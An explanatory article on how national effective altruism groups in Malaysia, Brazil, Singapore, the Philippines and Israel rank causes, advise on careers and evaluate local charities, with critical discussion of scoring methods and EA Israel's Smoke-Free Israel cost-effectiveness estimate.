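# Local priorities research by national effective altruism groups

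## What local priorities research is, and its two meanings

In local priorities research, national effective altruism groups work out which causes, charities and careers matter most in their own country. The term has two meanings. It can mean research into how people in a country can best help anyone, anywhere. For example, a group in Singapore might ask which of the world's large problems Singaporeans are well placed to work on. It can also mean research into how best to help people within the country, as when a group in Brazil asks which Brazilian health charities do the most good with a donation. Much of the argument over the practice stems from this difference.

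Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reason to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then try to act on what they find. In *Effective altruism*, Caviola describes its central question as how to do the most good "with a given amount of limited resources". Some members give away part of their income, and others choose a career by the good they expect it to do. Most believe that people's welfare counts equally wherever they live. For members in rich countries, this usually means giving abroad, because a sum that is tiny relative to a rich country's hospital budget can prevent a death in a poor country.

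A national group is an effective altruism organisation that serves people throughout one country. Volunteers run many of these groups, and most of the others have only one or two paid staff. A typical group supports city and university groups, translates the movement's texts, answers journalists' questions, helps members make tax-deductible donations to charities abroad and advises them on careers.

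### How the movement compares causes

These groups started from global priorities research, which studies how to use resources to do as much good as possible, wherever the beneficiaries live. It covers which global problems matter most, how to compare problems such as global health and threats to human survival, and which interventions work best against each, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why I've come to think global priorities research is more important*. It also includes philosophical questions, such as how much weight future generations deserve. Its best-known academic home was the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which has since closed, according to the accounts of EV UK (2025), a charity that shared its offices.

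The EA Forum's *Global priorities research* notes that 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice, ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. (The EA Forum is the movement's main discussion site.) Importance is how large the problem is, tractability is how readily people can solve it, and neglectedness is how little anyone is already doing about it. The formal version defines importance as the good done per percentage point of the problem solved, tractability as the percentage points solved per 1% increase in resources, and neglectedness as the percentage increase in resources from one more dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar.

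For a single programme, researchers can aim to estimate how much good it does per unit of money, which is called a cost-effectiveness analysis. In health, they often measure the good in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. A programme that spends $50,000 and adds 500 QALYs costs $100 per QALY. Any such estimate should be made against a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the programme, the donation or the research. If a group's guide moves a donation from a charity that would have used it to produce 3 QALYs to one that produces 10, the guide has added 7 QALYs.

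The American evaluator GiveWell does this kind of analysis on charities that mostly work in poor countries, often on low-cost measures such as malaria prevention. People in this debate measure everything else against the few charities it recommends, known as the GiveWell top charities. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that claims to technical expertise are central to how the movement's members understand and justify giving. This may partly explain why a national group would want its own research as well as translations of other people's.

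### Advice written for two countries

The more practical reason was career advice. In the *EA Survey 2024*, just over half of respondents lived outside the United States (34%) and the United Kingdom (13.5%). In many other countries, 40–80% of respondents belonged to a local group, compared with 21.9% in the United States and 25.8% in the United Kingdom. Yet 80,000 Hours listed people who wanted guidance specific to non-English-speaking countries, especially outside the US and UK, among those its advice did not serve well.

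In February 2020 the Local Career Advice Network, a network of group organisers, surveyed organisers of 27 groups in 15 countries about the career advice they could give (*Exploratory Careers Landscape Survey 2020*, 2021). Outside the US and UK, 13 of 18 organisers disagreed that existing career advice was adequate for their members, compared with 3 of 7 in those two countries. They differed more sharply on the supply of good local jobs, which 16 of the 18 said limited them and 6 of the 7 American and British organisers said helped.

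These numbers are small, and the network recruited partly through a mailing list of people already interested in its work, so the survey probably overstates the discontent. It had two respondents from Asia and none from Africa or South America. But it is fairly good evidence that the complaint was common among European, Canadian and Australasian organisers, whose countries are rich and in several cases English-speaking.

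Many people who struggle to find promising work where they live can't or won't move abroad. Agarwalla (2020), in *Local Career Advice Network Plan*, gave the usual reasons as family, visas, limited English and personal preference. Organisers at EA Sweden, in *How to identify your local high impact career opportunities*, reported that many committed members outside the US and UK had this problem finding work locally. They set out to map what Sweden offered to those who wanted to stay.

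Money can also be tied to one country. Some donors want to help only their compatriots, and some get tax relief only on gifts to charities that work in their own country. "Restricted resources" are money or people that will serve only one country because of law, tax rules, donors' wishes or ties to home. People who won't move abroad aren't necessarily restricted in this sense. For example, a researcher who will never leave Stockholm can still work on pandemics that would kill people everywhere.

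### Where the idea came from

Several people on the Forum discussed similar ideas before the practice had a name. Kleňha (2018), in *Policy prioritization in a developed country*, described Czech Priorities, a project for the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that runs cost-benefit studies of public policy. Kleňha had previously led the Czech effective altruism association. The plan was to hire economists to analyse about 70 policies over two years, then publish the best ones with the benefit, in korunas, of each koruna spent. One donor had promised a fifth of the budget, and the project still had to raise two million dollars.

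Kleňha at first planned to ask only donors who would not otherwise have funded AI safety, the movement's own growth or work in poor countries. This restriction implies that benefits to Czechs alone would not justify diverting money from those causes. After four months on the project, Kleňha thought that its effects on neighbouring countries and its value as a test case for others to copy might make it one of the best things to fund anywhere.

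*A framework for assessing the potential of EA development* (Chung, 2019) addresses a different problem, which is whether and how the movement should grow in a given place. Jah Ying Chung had noticed that organisers in Asia did not know how funders judged them (one asked, "Are we 'EA enough'?"), and interviewed 21 people, including funders and organisers. The resulting framework considers a group's record and its organisers' abilities and connections, then the place's existing sympathisers, talent, business and politics. Reviewers asked why Chung had not simply used importance, tractability and neglectedness. One organiser answered that those tests give "an outside view that is hard to act upon". Yi-Yang Chua, an organiser in Singapore and Malaysia, later combined the two approaches in a first ranking of causes for Singapore.

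By April 2020 Agarwalla and the career advice network were drafting a guide to help organisers find the most promising causes, jobs and organisations in their own countries. That July, Ángela Aristizábal asked in *Is region-level cause prioritization research valuable to spot promising long-term priority causes* (2020) whether such work could also improve the global list. Groups in poorer countries had produced lists of causes that differed surprisingly from the usual ones, and Aristizábal wondered whether a portfolio of regional causes might exist alongside the global ranking.

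One sceptical commenter went through the movement's main causes and found that each suited about five countries, usually scattered across continents. Alternative meats, for instance, suited Brazil, China, the US, Israel and India. The commenter argued that countries suit a cause because of structural traits, such as wealth or high meat consumption, that other countries share, so a great opportunity is unlikely to exist in one country alone. The argument is decent, though the commenter later conceded exceptions such as wars. But it leaves open which of the known causes a person in Bogotá should work on, and at which organisation. Another commenter separated research into local causes as a "means to create additional impact" from research into local causes as a "means to help locals". Aristizábal liked the distinction, but it then received no visible attention for almost three years.

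Chua gave the practice its name and definition in September 2020. The wording survives, lightly edited, on the EA Forum's *Local priorities research* (2022), a topic page that users maintain. Local priorities research is much like global priorities research, "except that it's narrowed down to a certain country", and it looks for the problems in a local context that "can best maximize impact both locally and globally". Chua meant applied work, such as choosing causes for a country, and left the philosophy to others. The list of activities was long:

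- ranking causes for the country
- profiling particular local problems
- researching high-impact career paths
- assessing risks
- surveying giving and philanthropy
- evaluating charities
- researching public policy
- studying where effective altruism agrees or clashes with local culture, religion and ethics

Chua was only 60% confident in the high-level arguments and saw the research mainly as a way to support community building, with career advice as its most important use. EA Israel, which went on to run a large charity evaluation programme, took up one item on this list but did not coin the term.

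### Whose resources, and who benefits

"Narrowed down to a certain country" can mean two things. In March 2023 Luis Mota Freitas, who posts on the Forum as LMF, pointed out that Chua's definition changed two features of global priorities research at once: whose resources the research is meant to guide and whom it is meant to help.

Changing only the resources gives context-specific research, which Mota Freitas first called "contextualization research". It is research into how people or money in a particular place can do the most good anywhere. The context could also be a profession, a career stage or one person's contacts. If two people have the same skills but only one knows government ministers, that person may do more good outside the movement's standard jobs.

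In the narrow sense, local priorities research looks for ways to do the most good for the people of one region, leaving out effects elsewhere. Mota Freitas proposed keeping the name "local priorities research" for this sense alone.

Global priorities research is about how to help everyone, whether with resources in general or with particular ones. Context-specific research is a branch of it that always starts from particular resources. Local priorities research in the narrow sense is about how to help one region, using resources from anywhere.

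That last clause matters because the two kinds of research can rank the same programmes differently. Suppose a disease-surveillance programme, as part of pandemic preparedness, would prevent 100 deaths at home and 900 abroad, while a road-safety programme at the same cost would prevent 200 deaths, all at home. Research in the narrow sense would rank road safety first because it prevents twice as many deaths at home. Context-specific research would rank surveillance first because it prevents five times as many deaths overall. Chua's definition doesn't settle which to choose, because nobody can maximise impact "both locally and globally" when the two rankings disagree without deciding how much each counts.

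A nurse might leave the Philippines for a better-paid job in Norway and send part of each salary to the best charities back home. Advice to do this belongs to Philippine research in the narrow sense, even though the job is in Norway, because it aims to help Filipinos. Mota Freitas made the same point about emigrants in general. A context-specific adviser might also recommend the move, but would then ask whether the money should go to the Philippines or elsewhere.

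Some charities are based in one country and work in another. In the narrow sense, Spanish local priorities research includes a Swiss charity that works in Spain but excludes a charity that is registered in Spain and treats patients in Mozambique, even if all its donors and employees are Spanish.

Sometimes both kinds of research reach the same answer. Malaria prevention in Burkina Faso, for example, is among the best things a local organiser could work on, whether the aim is to help Burkinabè or people anywhere. Mota Freitas expected such overlap to be less common in richer countries, and argued that groups should aim for context-specific research and do the narrow kind only where the two coincide.

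### The dispute over names

Sjir Hoeijmakers, who had discussed the question with Mota Freitas beforehand, at first opposed the narrower definition but later accepted it. He reasoned that if "global" in global priorities research refers to whom one wants to help, "local" should too. He still objected to "contextualization research", which he thought would mean nothing to a newcomer. In his view, "resource-specific" or "targeted" global priorities research would at least make clear that the work was a branch of global priorities research. Another commenter suggested "context-specific", which several people liked and Mota Freitas used in later comments.

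Older posts were a harder problem. An organiser who had run projects under the original name said all of them had been context-specific, and worried that readers would take Chua's post as a call for the narrow kind of research. The organiser suggested a new title or a disclaimer. Mota Freitas agreed that this confusion was the worst thing about reusing the term, but still thought the term was the most accurate one and was reluctant to ask earlier writers to make changes.

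The worry was reasonable, because the Forum's users had once ruled out the meaning that Mota Freitas gave the name. An early version of the EA Forum's *Local priorities research* page, preserved in its edit history, distinguished the practice from research "that aims to help a narrow group of people". The practice's purpose, according to that version, was "to leverage local opportunities, not to narrow the moral circle", the moral circle being everyone whose interests one takes into account. By November 2022 an editor had replaced the distinction with Chua's comparison to global priorities research, but the remark about the moral circle remained.

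Usage is still unsettled. The EA Forum uses the same topic heading for a comparison of countries for animal advocacy, a request for homelessness charities in San Francisco and a 2024 defence of giving to one's local food pantry. It is safest to use "local priorities research" for the whole practice, and to say "in the narrow sense" or "context-specific" whenever the difference would affect the conclusion.

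## Ranking causes and careers within a country

Choosing causes came first on Chua's list of what a national group could research. From July 2020 to March 2021, EA Malaysia volunteers Yi-Yang Chua, Lynn Tan, Chan Tzu Kit and Kaartik Nagarajan looked for the top causes in Malaysia, the best careers there and lessons for building the movement locally. They each worked on it for about two hours a week and had little research experience.

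### Eight causes for Malaysia

The team used a weighted factor model, in which researchers rate each option on several factors, then combine the ratings using fixed weights. It adapted the method from Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that researches ideas for new charities and trains people to start them. Lynn Tan had just been through the training.

The volunteers brainstormed 43 causes. Each then privately divided 100 points among possible factors for ranking them, according to how much each factor should count, and the team took the median for each factor. Neglectedness, cost-effectiveness and logistical difficulty had the highest medians. The volunteers rated all 43 causes from 1 to 5 on those three factors, without researching them first, and kept the top 12, mostly because they had no capacity for more. Several overlapped, so they merged the 12 into eight.

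The volunteers rated these eight causes on 12 factors. Nine factors, such as the strength of the evidence and the risk of doing harm, concerned impact and made up 60% of the score. The other 40% came from three limits on growth: how far the work could scale, and whether money and talented people were available. Each volunteer read about each cause for an hour and rated it alone, and the team again took medians. Where ratings differed by more than two points, the volunteers discussed them in 90-minute sessions and could then revise them.

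| Cause | Final score |
|---|---|
| Effective altruism community building | 71.22% |
| Welfare of farmed land animals | 70.76% |
| Mental health | 70.56% |
| AI risks | 65.13% |
| Financial literacy | 64.62% |
| Family planning | 61.17% |
| Welfare of farmed aquatic animals | 56.74% |
| Improving diversity and inclusion | 39.25% |

The top three causes are within 0.7 points of each other, which is too close to rank them. If the totals are percentages of the maximum and all 12 factors had counted equally, one extra point on one factor would have raised a cause's total by about 1.7 points.

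I would also be careful about first place.

The team's definition of community building included local priorities research and career planning, so the volunteers were partly rating their own project. Using medians limits the effect of one eccentric rater, but doesn't correct a bias that all the raters share.

The team acknowledged that its list was tentative. They thought another 40 hours of research would have a 90% chance of pushing at least one cause out of the top eight, and an 80% chance of leaving at least four in place. They also thought that promoting growth-friendly economic policy would probably have made the list if anyone had included it among the candidates. Outsiders can't easily check the results because the team didn't publish what they had read or the reasons for each score.

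They concluded that the research "did not generate highly decision-relevant insights". It confirmed their hunch about the most important cause and made them more confident about carrying on as part-time volunteers. It didn't show whether paying a full-time organiser would be worthwhile. They wished they had estimated how valuable the findings might be before starting the research.

Jamie Harris commented that the team seemed to be redoing the movement's cause research from scratch in a short time. Harris would have taken the commonly recommended causes, plus perhaps a couple of others, and asked how promising each looked in Malaysia. Chua agreed, and added a note to the post advising groups not to start with the team's method. EA Singapore had done roughly what Harris suggested, which Chua said had left more time for deeper research. The Malaysian team had wanted to test a method, reach a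 consensus with members who favoured causes outside the usual list, and avoid missing anything promising. Chua didn't think these were good reasons. Consensus seems a better reason than Chua allowed, since volunteers are unlikely to work for long on causes they never agreed to.

But the team's top eight left out three causes that Brian Tan, a co-founder of EA Philippines, thought had a strong case for inclusion: pandemic preparedness, better decision-making in institutions such as government, and health and development in the poorest parts of Malaysia. Tan also suggested looking at climate change and the response to COVID-19. It is odd that the volunteers, working during a pandemic, included financial literacy but not pandemic preparedness. Tan questioned the inclusion of financial literacy and diversity in particular. The team replied that its members' ratings of those two had varied hugely,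 and Chua wouldn't have been surprised to see both drop out next time.

Tan also asked for a few basic numbers, such as how many animals Malaysian farms produce each year or what share of Malaysians have a mental health disorder. In reply to another reader, Chua said that mental health received 1% of Malaysia's health budget, below the average for upper-middle-income countries. A donor can learn more about neglectedness from that figure than from a rating of 4 out of 5.

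### Fifty-nine causes for Brazil

The Brazilian charity evaluator doebem wanted a ranking for a more specific purpose, to decide where to look for charities to recommend. In the study described by its executive director, Gisele Fior, staff and members of Effective Altruism Brazil mapped 59 social problems that cause poverty or result from it, in seven areas such as health, housing and education. Sixteen experts volunteered to rate the problems in their own fields for importance, tractability and neglectedness, with at least two experts per area. Tractability made up 50% of the combined score and the other two 25% each. Fior explained that tractability counted more because doebem works by sending donations to organisations that carry out solutions.

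Staff, board members and volunteers then compared the top problem from each area, using official statistics, research, news and their own judgement. They chose chronic non-communicable diseases (such as heart disease and diabetes), hunger and malnutrition, and lack of access to treated water. Adding the next-ranked problems from these areas didn't change the order. The top problem in housing was "real estate speculation", and one reader asked what the problem was and how anyone could solve it.

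Fior admitted that the study had too few experts, from too narrow a range of backgrounds, and relied mostly on qualitative judgements. The results also depended on the order of the steps. For example, the second-best cause in health might have ranked above the best one in housing, but only the best cause in each area went straight into the comparison between areas. And since experts rated only their own fields, a 4 from a housing specialist may not have meant the same as a 4 from a doctor.

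Given all this, Fior's conclusion that the three causes "yield the highest social impact per monetary unit" is too strong. Nobody had yet estimated costs. doebem did so later, when it screened charities working on the chosen causes and ran cost-effectiveness analyses on a shortlist. Fior also said that doebem would support the most effective organisations whatever their cause, so the ranking mainly determined where the staff searched first. This is a sensible use of a rough ranking, because the staff could still correct a mistake when they looked at individual charities.

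A commenter from CEARCH, a group that researches causes and makes grants, agreed that work on chronic diseases could be highly cost-effective. The examples were all specific policies, such as cutting salt in food, taxing sugary drinks and banning trans fats. A hospital charity that treats late-stage heart disease belongs to the same cause but could easily do far less good per dollar. EA Malaysia warned that the conclusions from its own list could change dramatically once someone looked at particular interventions.

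Another commenter asked whether doebem had considered animal welfare. The number of poultry in Brazil rose by 78% from 2002 to 2022, and fish farming output rose by 266% from 2000 to 2020. Before rating anything, doebem had limited its scope to poverty and human development, so animal welfare was not among the 59 causes. EA Malaysia had no such limit and ranked farmed land animals second.

### What an average of ratings leaves out

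Weights can also decide the winner. Here are three invented causes, with ratings out of 5:

| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Equal weights | doebem's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.75 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.67 | 4.0 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 | 3.0 |

Cause A beats cause B on equal weights and loses on doebem's, although nobody has learned anything new about either.

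In the formal version of the framework, researchers multiply the three factors, so none of them has a weight and halving any one halves the result. The forum post *Weighted Factor Models* explains that when researchers average factors that really multiply, a high rating on one can make up for a rating near zero on another. For example, Cause C is huge and neglected, but it still ties with Cause B on equal weights even though almost nobody can do anything about it.

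*Weighted Factor Models* recommends the geometric mean, which for three equally weighted factors means multiplying the ratings and taking the cube root. B then scores 3.56 and C scores 2.92. In a comment on the post, someone whose report it had used as an example agreed that researchers shouldn't use a weighted average blindly. Switching to the geometric mean wouldn't have affected that report's results, though.

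The larger problem is that a 5-point scale compresses differences that may be many-fold, and a geometric mean doesn't solve it. If each extra point for importance or neglectedness stands for a tenfold difference, and each extra point for tractability stands for a doubling, then cause A is 100 times as important as B, 10 times as neglected and a quarter as tractable. An extra dollar would then do 250 times as much good in A. Yet the equal-weight averages differ by less than 10%, and B scores higher under doebem's weights.

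These numbers are made up, but real causes may follow the same pattern. On 80,000 Hours' scales, importance can vary by eight orders of magnitude between problems and tractability by only four. If causes within Brazil vary similarly, doebem gave the most weight to tractability, the factor that varies least.

There is a decent argument for limiting how much any one factor can affect a score, which Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* calls "sandboxing". In a cost-effectiveness analysis, one enormous and doubtful number can outweigh everything else, as when a programme might affect billions of animals but has a tiny chance of working. A weighted factor model prevents this, which helps volunteers who have read about a cause for an hour and would be guessing at most of the inputs.

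But Charity Entrepreneurship warned that the model can make non-numerical judgements look numerical. It spent 80 hours on each of its top ideas and used the model alongside cost-effectiveness analysis, expert views and a more open-ended review. It expected the model to get a quarter to a half of the weight in the final decision. EA Malaysia used the scoring table alone. A table like this is probably good enough to drop a cause that scores 39% when others score 70%. To choose among those near 70%, a group would do better to estimate, even roughly, how many people or animals a particular programme could help and at what cost.

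### Career guides in Singapore and the Philippines

Chua spent much less time ranking causes in Singapore, just 12 hours in March 2020, because Chua was already convinced there was enough evidence to focus on AI risk and farmed animals. A basic board of high-impact jobs took another 20 hours. The largest item in Chua's log for that year was 106 hours on a guide to careers in technical AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

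The guide is a good example of context-specific research. Singapore produced 16 of the world's top 1% of AI papers in 2019, compared with 1,897 for the United States, so Chua told people who could do this research abroad that they would probably achieve more there. For those who had to stay, the guide listed three promising research groups, the skills one of them looked for and the technology companies worth applying to. Chua was 70% confident that the career was among the five best in Singapore.

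Chua wasn't an AI researcher, and readers found mistakes in the guide. It cited one researcher in support of a claim the researcher had not made, and Chua reworded the passage. Another reader pointed out that SenseTime, one of the recommended employers, was on a US blacklist over surveillance in Xinjiang. Both corrections came from unpaid readers, which is a good reason to publish such work early and invite comments.

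In January 2021, Yi-Yang Chua and Tan Zhi Xuan published a shorter guide, *Singapore AI Policy Career Guide*. After about 30 hours of work, they were 60% confident that AI policy was also among the top five. By 2026 Singapore had a three-month residential fellowship for AI safety researchers, though there is no evidence that the guides contributed to it.

Other organisers could draw on the Local Career Advice Network (LCAN). According to the network's *What was LCAN?*, the project ran from 2019 to 2020 and about ten people were active in it. Its organisers announced on the EA Forum that a preliminary version of their guide was ready, with case studies of how groups had done such research. The network's founder guessed that sharing work could save organisers a fifth of the time they spent on career research, but said the benefits were hard to measure.

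Brian Tan began researching causes and careers for Filipinos in March 2020. In EA Philippines' report on that year, he explained that most of the group's members would have had to study or work abroad to enter the careers that 80,000 Hours ranked highest. *Cause Prioritization and High-Impact Careers Research* (Tan, 2020) gathers problems, organisations, roles and charity ideas in a spreadsheet, which Tan stopped updating in December 2020.

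The next 15 months are better documented. Tan estimated in *EA Philippines’ achievements during our Community Building Grant* that the group spent 15% of its grant-funded time on local priorities research, and rated the impact of this work as medium, below that of supporting student groups or advising people on careers.

One piece of writing, a profile of mental health in the Philippines by two student interns, had clear results. About 80 people came to an online event about it. Tan thought that without the profile, the group would probably not have won an $11,000 grant to research ideas for new mental health charities in Southeast Asia, or would have done that research less well.

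Interns also finished three reports that the group never published: a guide to becoming a clinical psychologist, a guide to getting a computer science PhD abroad, and a summary of what five Filipino computer scientists thought about AI safety. Tan doubted that supervising the interns had been a good use of time. The group's job board usually listed about 50 openings, but Tan knew of nobody who had found a job or internship through it.

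Tan thought a more important result was realising that the group should support projects for which Filipinos had a comparative advantage. Three members founded Animal Empathy Philippines, which builds a community of animal advocates, and received a $64,000 grant. Two EA Philippines members who were interns at the Fish Welfare Initiative started a fish welfare project called Makaisda.

It is hard to tell how much the research contributed to either. Tan's evidence on Makaisda is that one of the interns wouldn't have joined the Fish Welfare Initiative without EA Philippines. This supports the value of having a group, but is only weak evidence for the value of its research. Tan also cautioned that these projects weren't yet directly improving lives cost-effectively and might never do so.

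### Starting from local knowledge and local strengths

Earlier research in the Philippines began with global lists of causes, such as 80,000 Hours' problem profiles. In 2026 Sam Ackary, a former co-director of EA Philippines, proposed starting with the country's own problems instead. Ackary suspected that the global lists miss causes that are neglected, tractable and particularly relevant to the Philippines, and that many Filipinos already want to work on politics, governance, education and corruption but lack support.

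Ackary asked for $940, most of it to pay for about 46 hours of work at $15 an hour. The plan was to interview 8 to 12 people, including some from outside the movement, over six to eight weeks, then write one sample cause profile and a short report on whether a full study would be worthwhile. About ten Filipinos who had founded projects as members of EA Philippines would review the findings. No findings appear to be public yet.

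This is nearly the opposite of what Harris recommended to EA Malaysia. Interviews should be good at revealing who could work on a problem and what has stopped them, information no global list can supply. They are less good at showing how large a problem is or how much a solution would achieve, so much will depend on the numbers in the sample profile. Ackary acknowledged that the interviewees might mostly share the movement's assumptions. Ackary also required a cause to have both high potential impact and people able to act on it, and the second requirement might have saved EA Malaysia some time.

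In 2026, EA Israel took the movement's global priorities as given and, without using a scoring table, looked for those that Israelis are unusually well placed to work on. In an application for $20,000 to run a second national summit, it argued that Israel has an exceptional concentration of talent in AI, biotechnology and cybersecurity, but that too little of it goes towards the world's most pressing problems. The group wanted to steer professionals towards AI safety and biosecurity in particular, because it thought Israel's position in these industries would multiply the effect of each career change.

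The evidence that summits achieve this is still thin. The first one, in January 2026, drew 220 people. About 50 of them answered a survey question about its effect on their careers, and 55%, or roughly 27 people, predicted that it would have one. EA Israel also described a few individual cases. A class-action lawyer who first heard about biosecurity at the summit is now helping to build a case for regulating synthetic biology in Israel, which is what the group hoped for. A computer science engineer, however, left the field for sustainable development.

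## Evaluating charities within a country

Before EA Israel ran summits, it tried to find out which Israeli charities do the most good. In 2020 it produced a report with a charity called Animals, and it also planned a prize for effective Israeli charities. One commenter on the plan guessed that EA Israel wouldn't find any charity to rival GiveWell's recommendations, and expected little effect on local donations because few people care about both effectiveness and giving locally. The commenter thought most of the value would come from what EA Israel's members learned about evaluation, and from other groups copying the idea in countries such as India, where more local charities might be outstanding.

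EA Israel went ahead with a much bigger programme called Maximum Impact. It reasoned that many donors will at first consider only charities close to home, but that some might later give abroad if someone got them interested in effectiveness.

### Twenty-one analyses

According to EA Israel's *Local charity evaluation*, more than 160 Israeli charities applied to the ten-month pilot. EA Israel chose 25, and 21 of them published a cost-effectiveness analysis. Fifteen charities received research grants of about $6,000 each (EA Israel later gave the figure as $5,200), which mostly paid for a researcher. The researchers were master's and doctoral students, many of them economists. Volunteers from EA Israel managed the projects. The group's head of research, an economist who had specialised in evaluation at the Bank of Israel, met the teams every month.

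Three outside judges then reviewed the reports. They came from Charity Entrepreneurship and from J-PAL and IDinsight, two organisations that test anti-poverty programmes. EA Israel gave $24,000 to each of three winners and set aside another $26,000 to match donations to any charity that had published a report.

Over half of the analyses were quasi-experimental, meaning that they compared people who had received a programme with similar people who hadn't, without random assignment. EA Israel told a commenter that most of the teams had used evidence the charities had already gathered, and that the stated average cost of $6,300 per analysis mostly left out the cost of collecting it. This may explain why the figure seems remarkably low for studies of this kind.

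The figure leaves out other things too. The whole programme cost $224,000, or about $10,700 per published analysis. Without the $72,000 in prizes and $26,000 in matching money, the cost is $6,000 each, so the lower figure probably covers only the research and its management. Neither figure includes the charities' own time, which averaged 157 hours per analysis, or nearly two years of full-time work across all 21. A group copying the programme could reasonably skip the prizes, but it would still need charities with good data and staff who have time for the work.

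EA Israel found that size, wealth and age didn't clearly predict which charities would do well in the pilot, although programmes less than two years old struggled to gather enough information. The best predictor was whether a charity already collected data on its work. This is a problem for anyone looking for the best charities in a country, because a very effective charity with poor records would have done badly.

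The winners were Smoke-Free Israel, which lobbies for higher tobacco taxes; NALA, which brings running water to schools in Ethiopia; and Kav LaOved, which helps migrant workers in Israel recover unpaid wages. NALA would have been ineligible under the narrow sense of local priorities research, but EA Israel had admitted Israeli charities that help people abroad. EA Israel also praised Better Plate, a programme for start-ups that make alternatives to animal products, but gave it no prize.

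NALA used existing infrastructure to bring the water to schools, which kept costs down. The water was only safe for washing, so while working through how the project was supposed to help, the researcher asked how NALA made sure that children didn't drink it. NALA's staff had thought it was obvious that the water wasn't for drinking, but realised that the children might not know. Asking a question like this takes little effort and could matter more than the final estimate.

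### The Smoke-Free Israel estimate

EA Israel's most striking result was that Smoke-Free Israel might be more effective than GiveWell's top charities. A recent change to the government's tobacco tax policy had left loopholes. According to EA Israel, Smoke-Free Israel petitioned outside legal bodies to help force the issue back onto the agenda, then gave legislators data and expert opinions. EA Israel estimated the benefit at 7.18 QALYs per dollar.

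Taken literally, 7.18 QALYs per dollar means a year of healthy life cost 14 cents. Someone may have swapped the units and meant $7.18 per QALY. Suppose the campaign cost $100,000 and each person who quit smoking gained five QALYs. At 7.18 QALYs per dollar, about 144,000 people would have had to quit because of the campaign, in a country of about ten million where most people don't smoke. At $7.18 per QALY, fewer than 3,000 would have had to quit.

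A comparison with GiveWell supports the same conclusion. GiveWell has said it has moved $2.6 billion to the organisations it recommends, and its estimates imply that this has averted 340,000 deaths, at about $7,600 each. If each death averted adds 50 QALYs, the cost is about $150 per QALY. A charity that produced a QALY for 14 cents would be about a thousand times as cost-effective. EA Israel said only that the charity "might be competitive with top charities", which would be an odd way to describe such a result. But the group repeated "7.18 QALYs per dollar" in its evaluation of the pilot a few weeks later, so it's hard to be sure which it meant.

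A commenter also asked whether the analysis assumed that the reform would never have happened without Smoke-Free Israel, when the campaign might only have made it happen slightly earlier. EA Israel replied that, according to the charity's staff, nobody else had been pushing the legislation forward, but it admitted that the staff might be biased.

Edo Arad, who had reviewed the report internally, checked it again and couldn't find any explicit allowance for the possibility that the tax would have been raised later anyway. Arad thought accounting for this could reduce the estimate by a factor of three to ten. Most of the estimated benefit came from people quitting smoking, and many of them would still have quit if the same tax had arrived a couple of years later. For example, if an analysis credits a campaign with 20 years of higher taxes, but the government would have raised them two years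 later anyway, the campaign caused only a tenth of the benefit.

| Meaning of the figure | Cost per QALY | After a 3-fold cut | After a 10-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18 QALYs per dollar | $0.14 | $0.42 | $1.39 |
| $7.18 per QALY | $7.18 | $21.54 | $71.80 |

Even the worst of these figures is about half the rough GiveWell figure of $150. But EA Israel picked the best result from 21 uncertain analyses, and the best of many uncertain estimates is usually too optimistic. An outside evaluator should redo the calculation before anyone relies on it. EA Israel invited people to do this when it announced the result.

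The benefits also depend on cigarettes staying expensive. Israel ranked 10th of 37 countries in the 2025 Tobacco Control Scale, a European comparison of anti-smoking policies, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Israel Climbs European Tobacco-Control Ranking Despite Lagging Taxes*. But it received only 11 points for pricing, five fewer than in the previous edition. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel had raised tobacco taxes again in 2024, but that researchers warned the recent increases hadn't kept up with inflation and purchasing power. If the original analysis assumed that the higher price would last, its estimate is too high. However, a government that lets its tobacco taxes lose value might not have fixed them without outside pressure, which slightly strengthens the case that the campaign mattered.

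Smoke-Free Israel was still active in August 2025, when Shira Kislev of the charity wrote the Israeli edition of an index of the tobacco industry's interference in policy, with help from the charity's legal counsel (Kislev, 2025, *Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*). But in 2023 the charity could use only a limited amount of extra money and had no plans to expand abroad. EA Israel agreed that it could not replace the Against Malaria Foundation as a charity for everyone to support.

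The same commenter worried that people would hear about Smoke-Free Israel and conclude that charities working on Israeli health or politics are generally among the best. One charity that won, or hastened, one tax reform doesn't justify that conclusion. The early commenter's prediction that EA Israel would find no rival to GiveWell's charities may well have been wrong, but Smoke-Free Israel has little use for more money, so it doesn't give donors much reason to change their plans.

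### What the programme changed

EA Israel evaluated the pilot in September 2023, using questionnaires from 19 charities and interviews with 15. Its reported response rate of about 86% implies that it sent the questionnaire to 22 charities, although it had chosen 25. Researchers at Rethink Priorities, a think tank associated with the movement, helped design the questions.

The charities rated the programme 8.2 out of 10 on average. Thirteen of the 19 reported major changes to the charity programme they had evaluated, and 12 said they had become better at monitoring and evaluation. Only 10 told EA Israel they had become more willing to take drastic steps, such as changing staff or cancelling ineffective programmes. One chief executive said the research hadn't led to big changes because the researcher had remained an outsider. Another said the charity now constantly asked how effective its work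 was.

The charities reported these results themselves, to a group that had given many of them money and might do so again. EA Israel hadn't checked whether the changes helped anyone. The answers are more useful as a guide to running such a programme than as evidence of its impact. The charities rated research grants 4.75 out of 5, paid researchers slightly lower, and volunteers lowest. They said firm deadlines and personal help from researchers had got them to finish, while prizes and matched donations had mattered less. EA Israel thought it could save about $90,000, or 40% of the total cost, by dropping most of the financial incentives other than the grants.

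Donors were much harder to win over. In about a month, they gave only $10,000 to the outstanding charities through the programme's website, less than half of a single prize. EA Israel found it promising that over 85% of donors had supported the most effective charities, although donations to any participating charity would have been matched. But the $10,000 is hard to interpret, because some donors may have given only to get the matching money, and others may have given to the same charities anyway. Five of the 15 charities interviewed were disappointed with the help they got finding donors. EA Israel admitted that it had probably oversold this help when recruiting them.

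Fifteen of the 21 charities had already used the analyses to raise money themselves, and EA Israel reported an average of more than six grant applications per charity in three months. This could affect far more money than the website did. However, EA Israel recognised that a weak charity might cite its analysis as proof that it was rigorous, even if the results were poor. If that charity then won a grant that would otherwise have gone to a better one, the programme would have done harm. Publishing all the reports should reduce this risk if funders read them.

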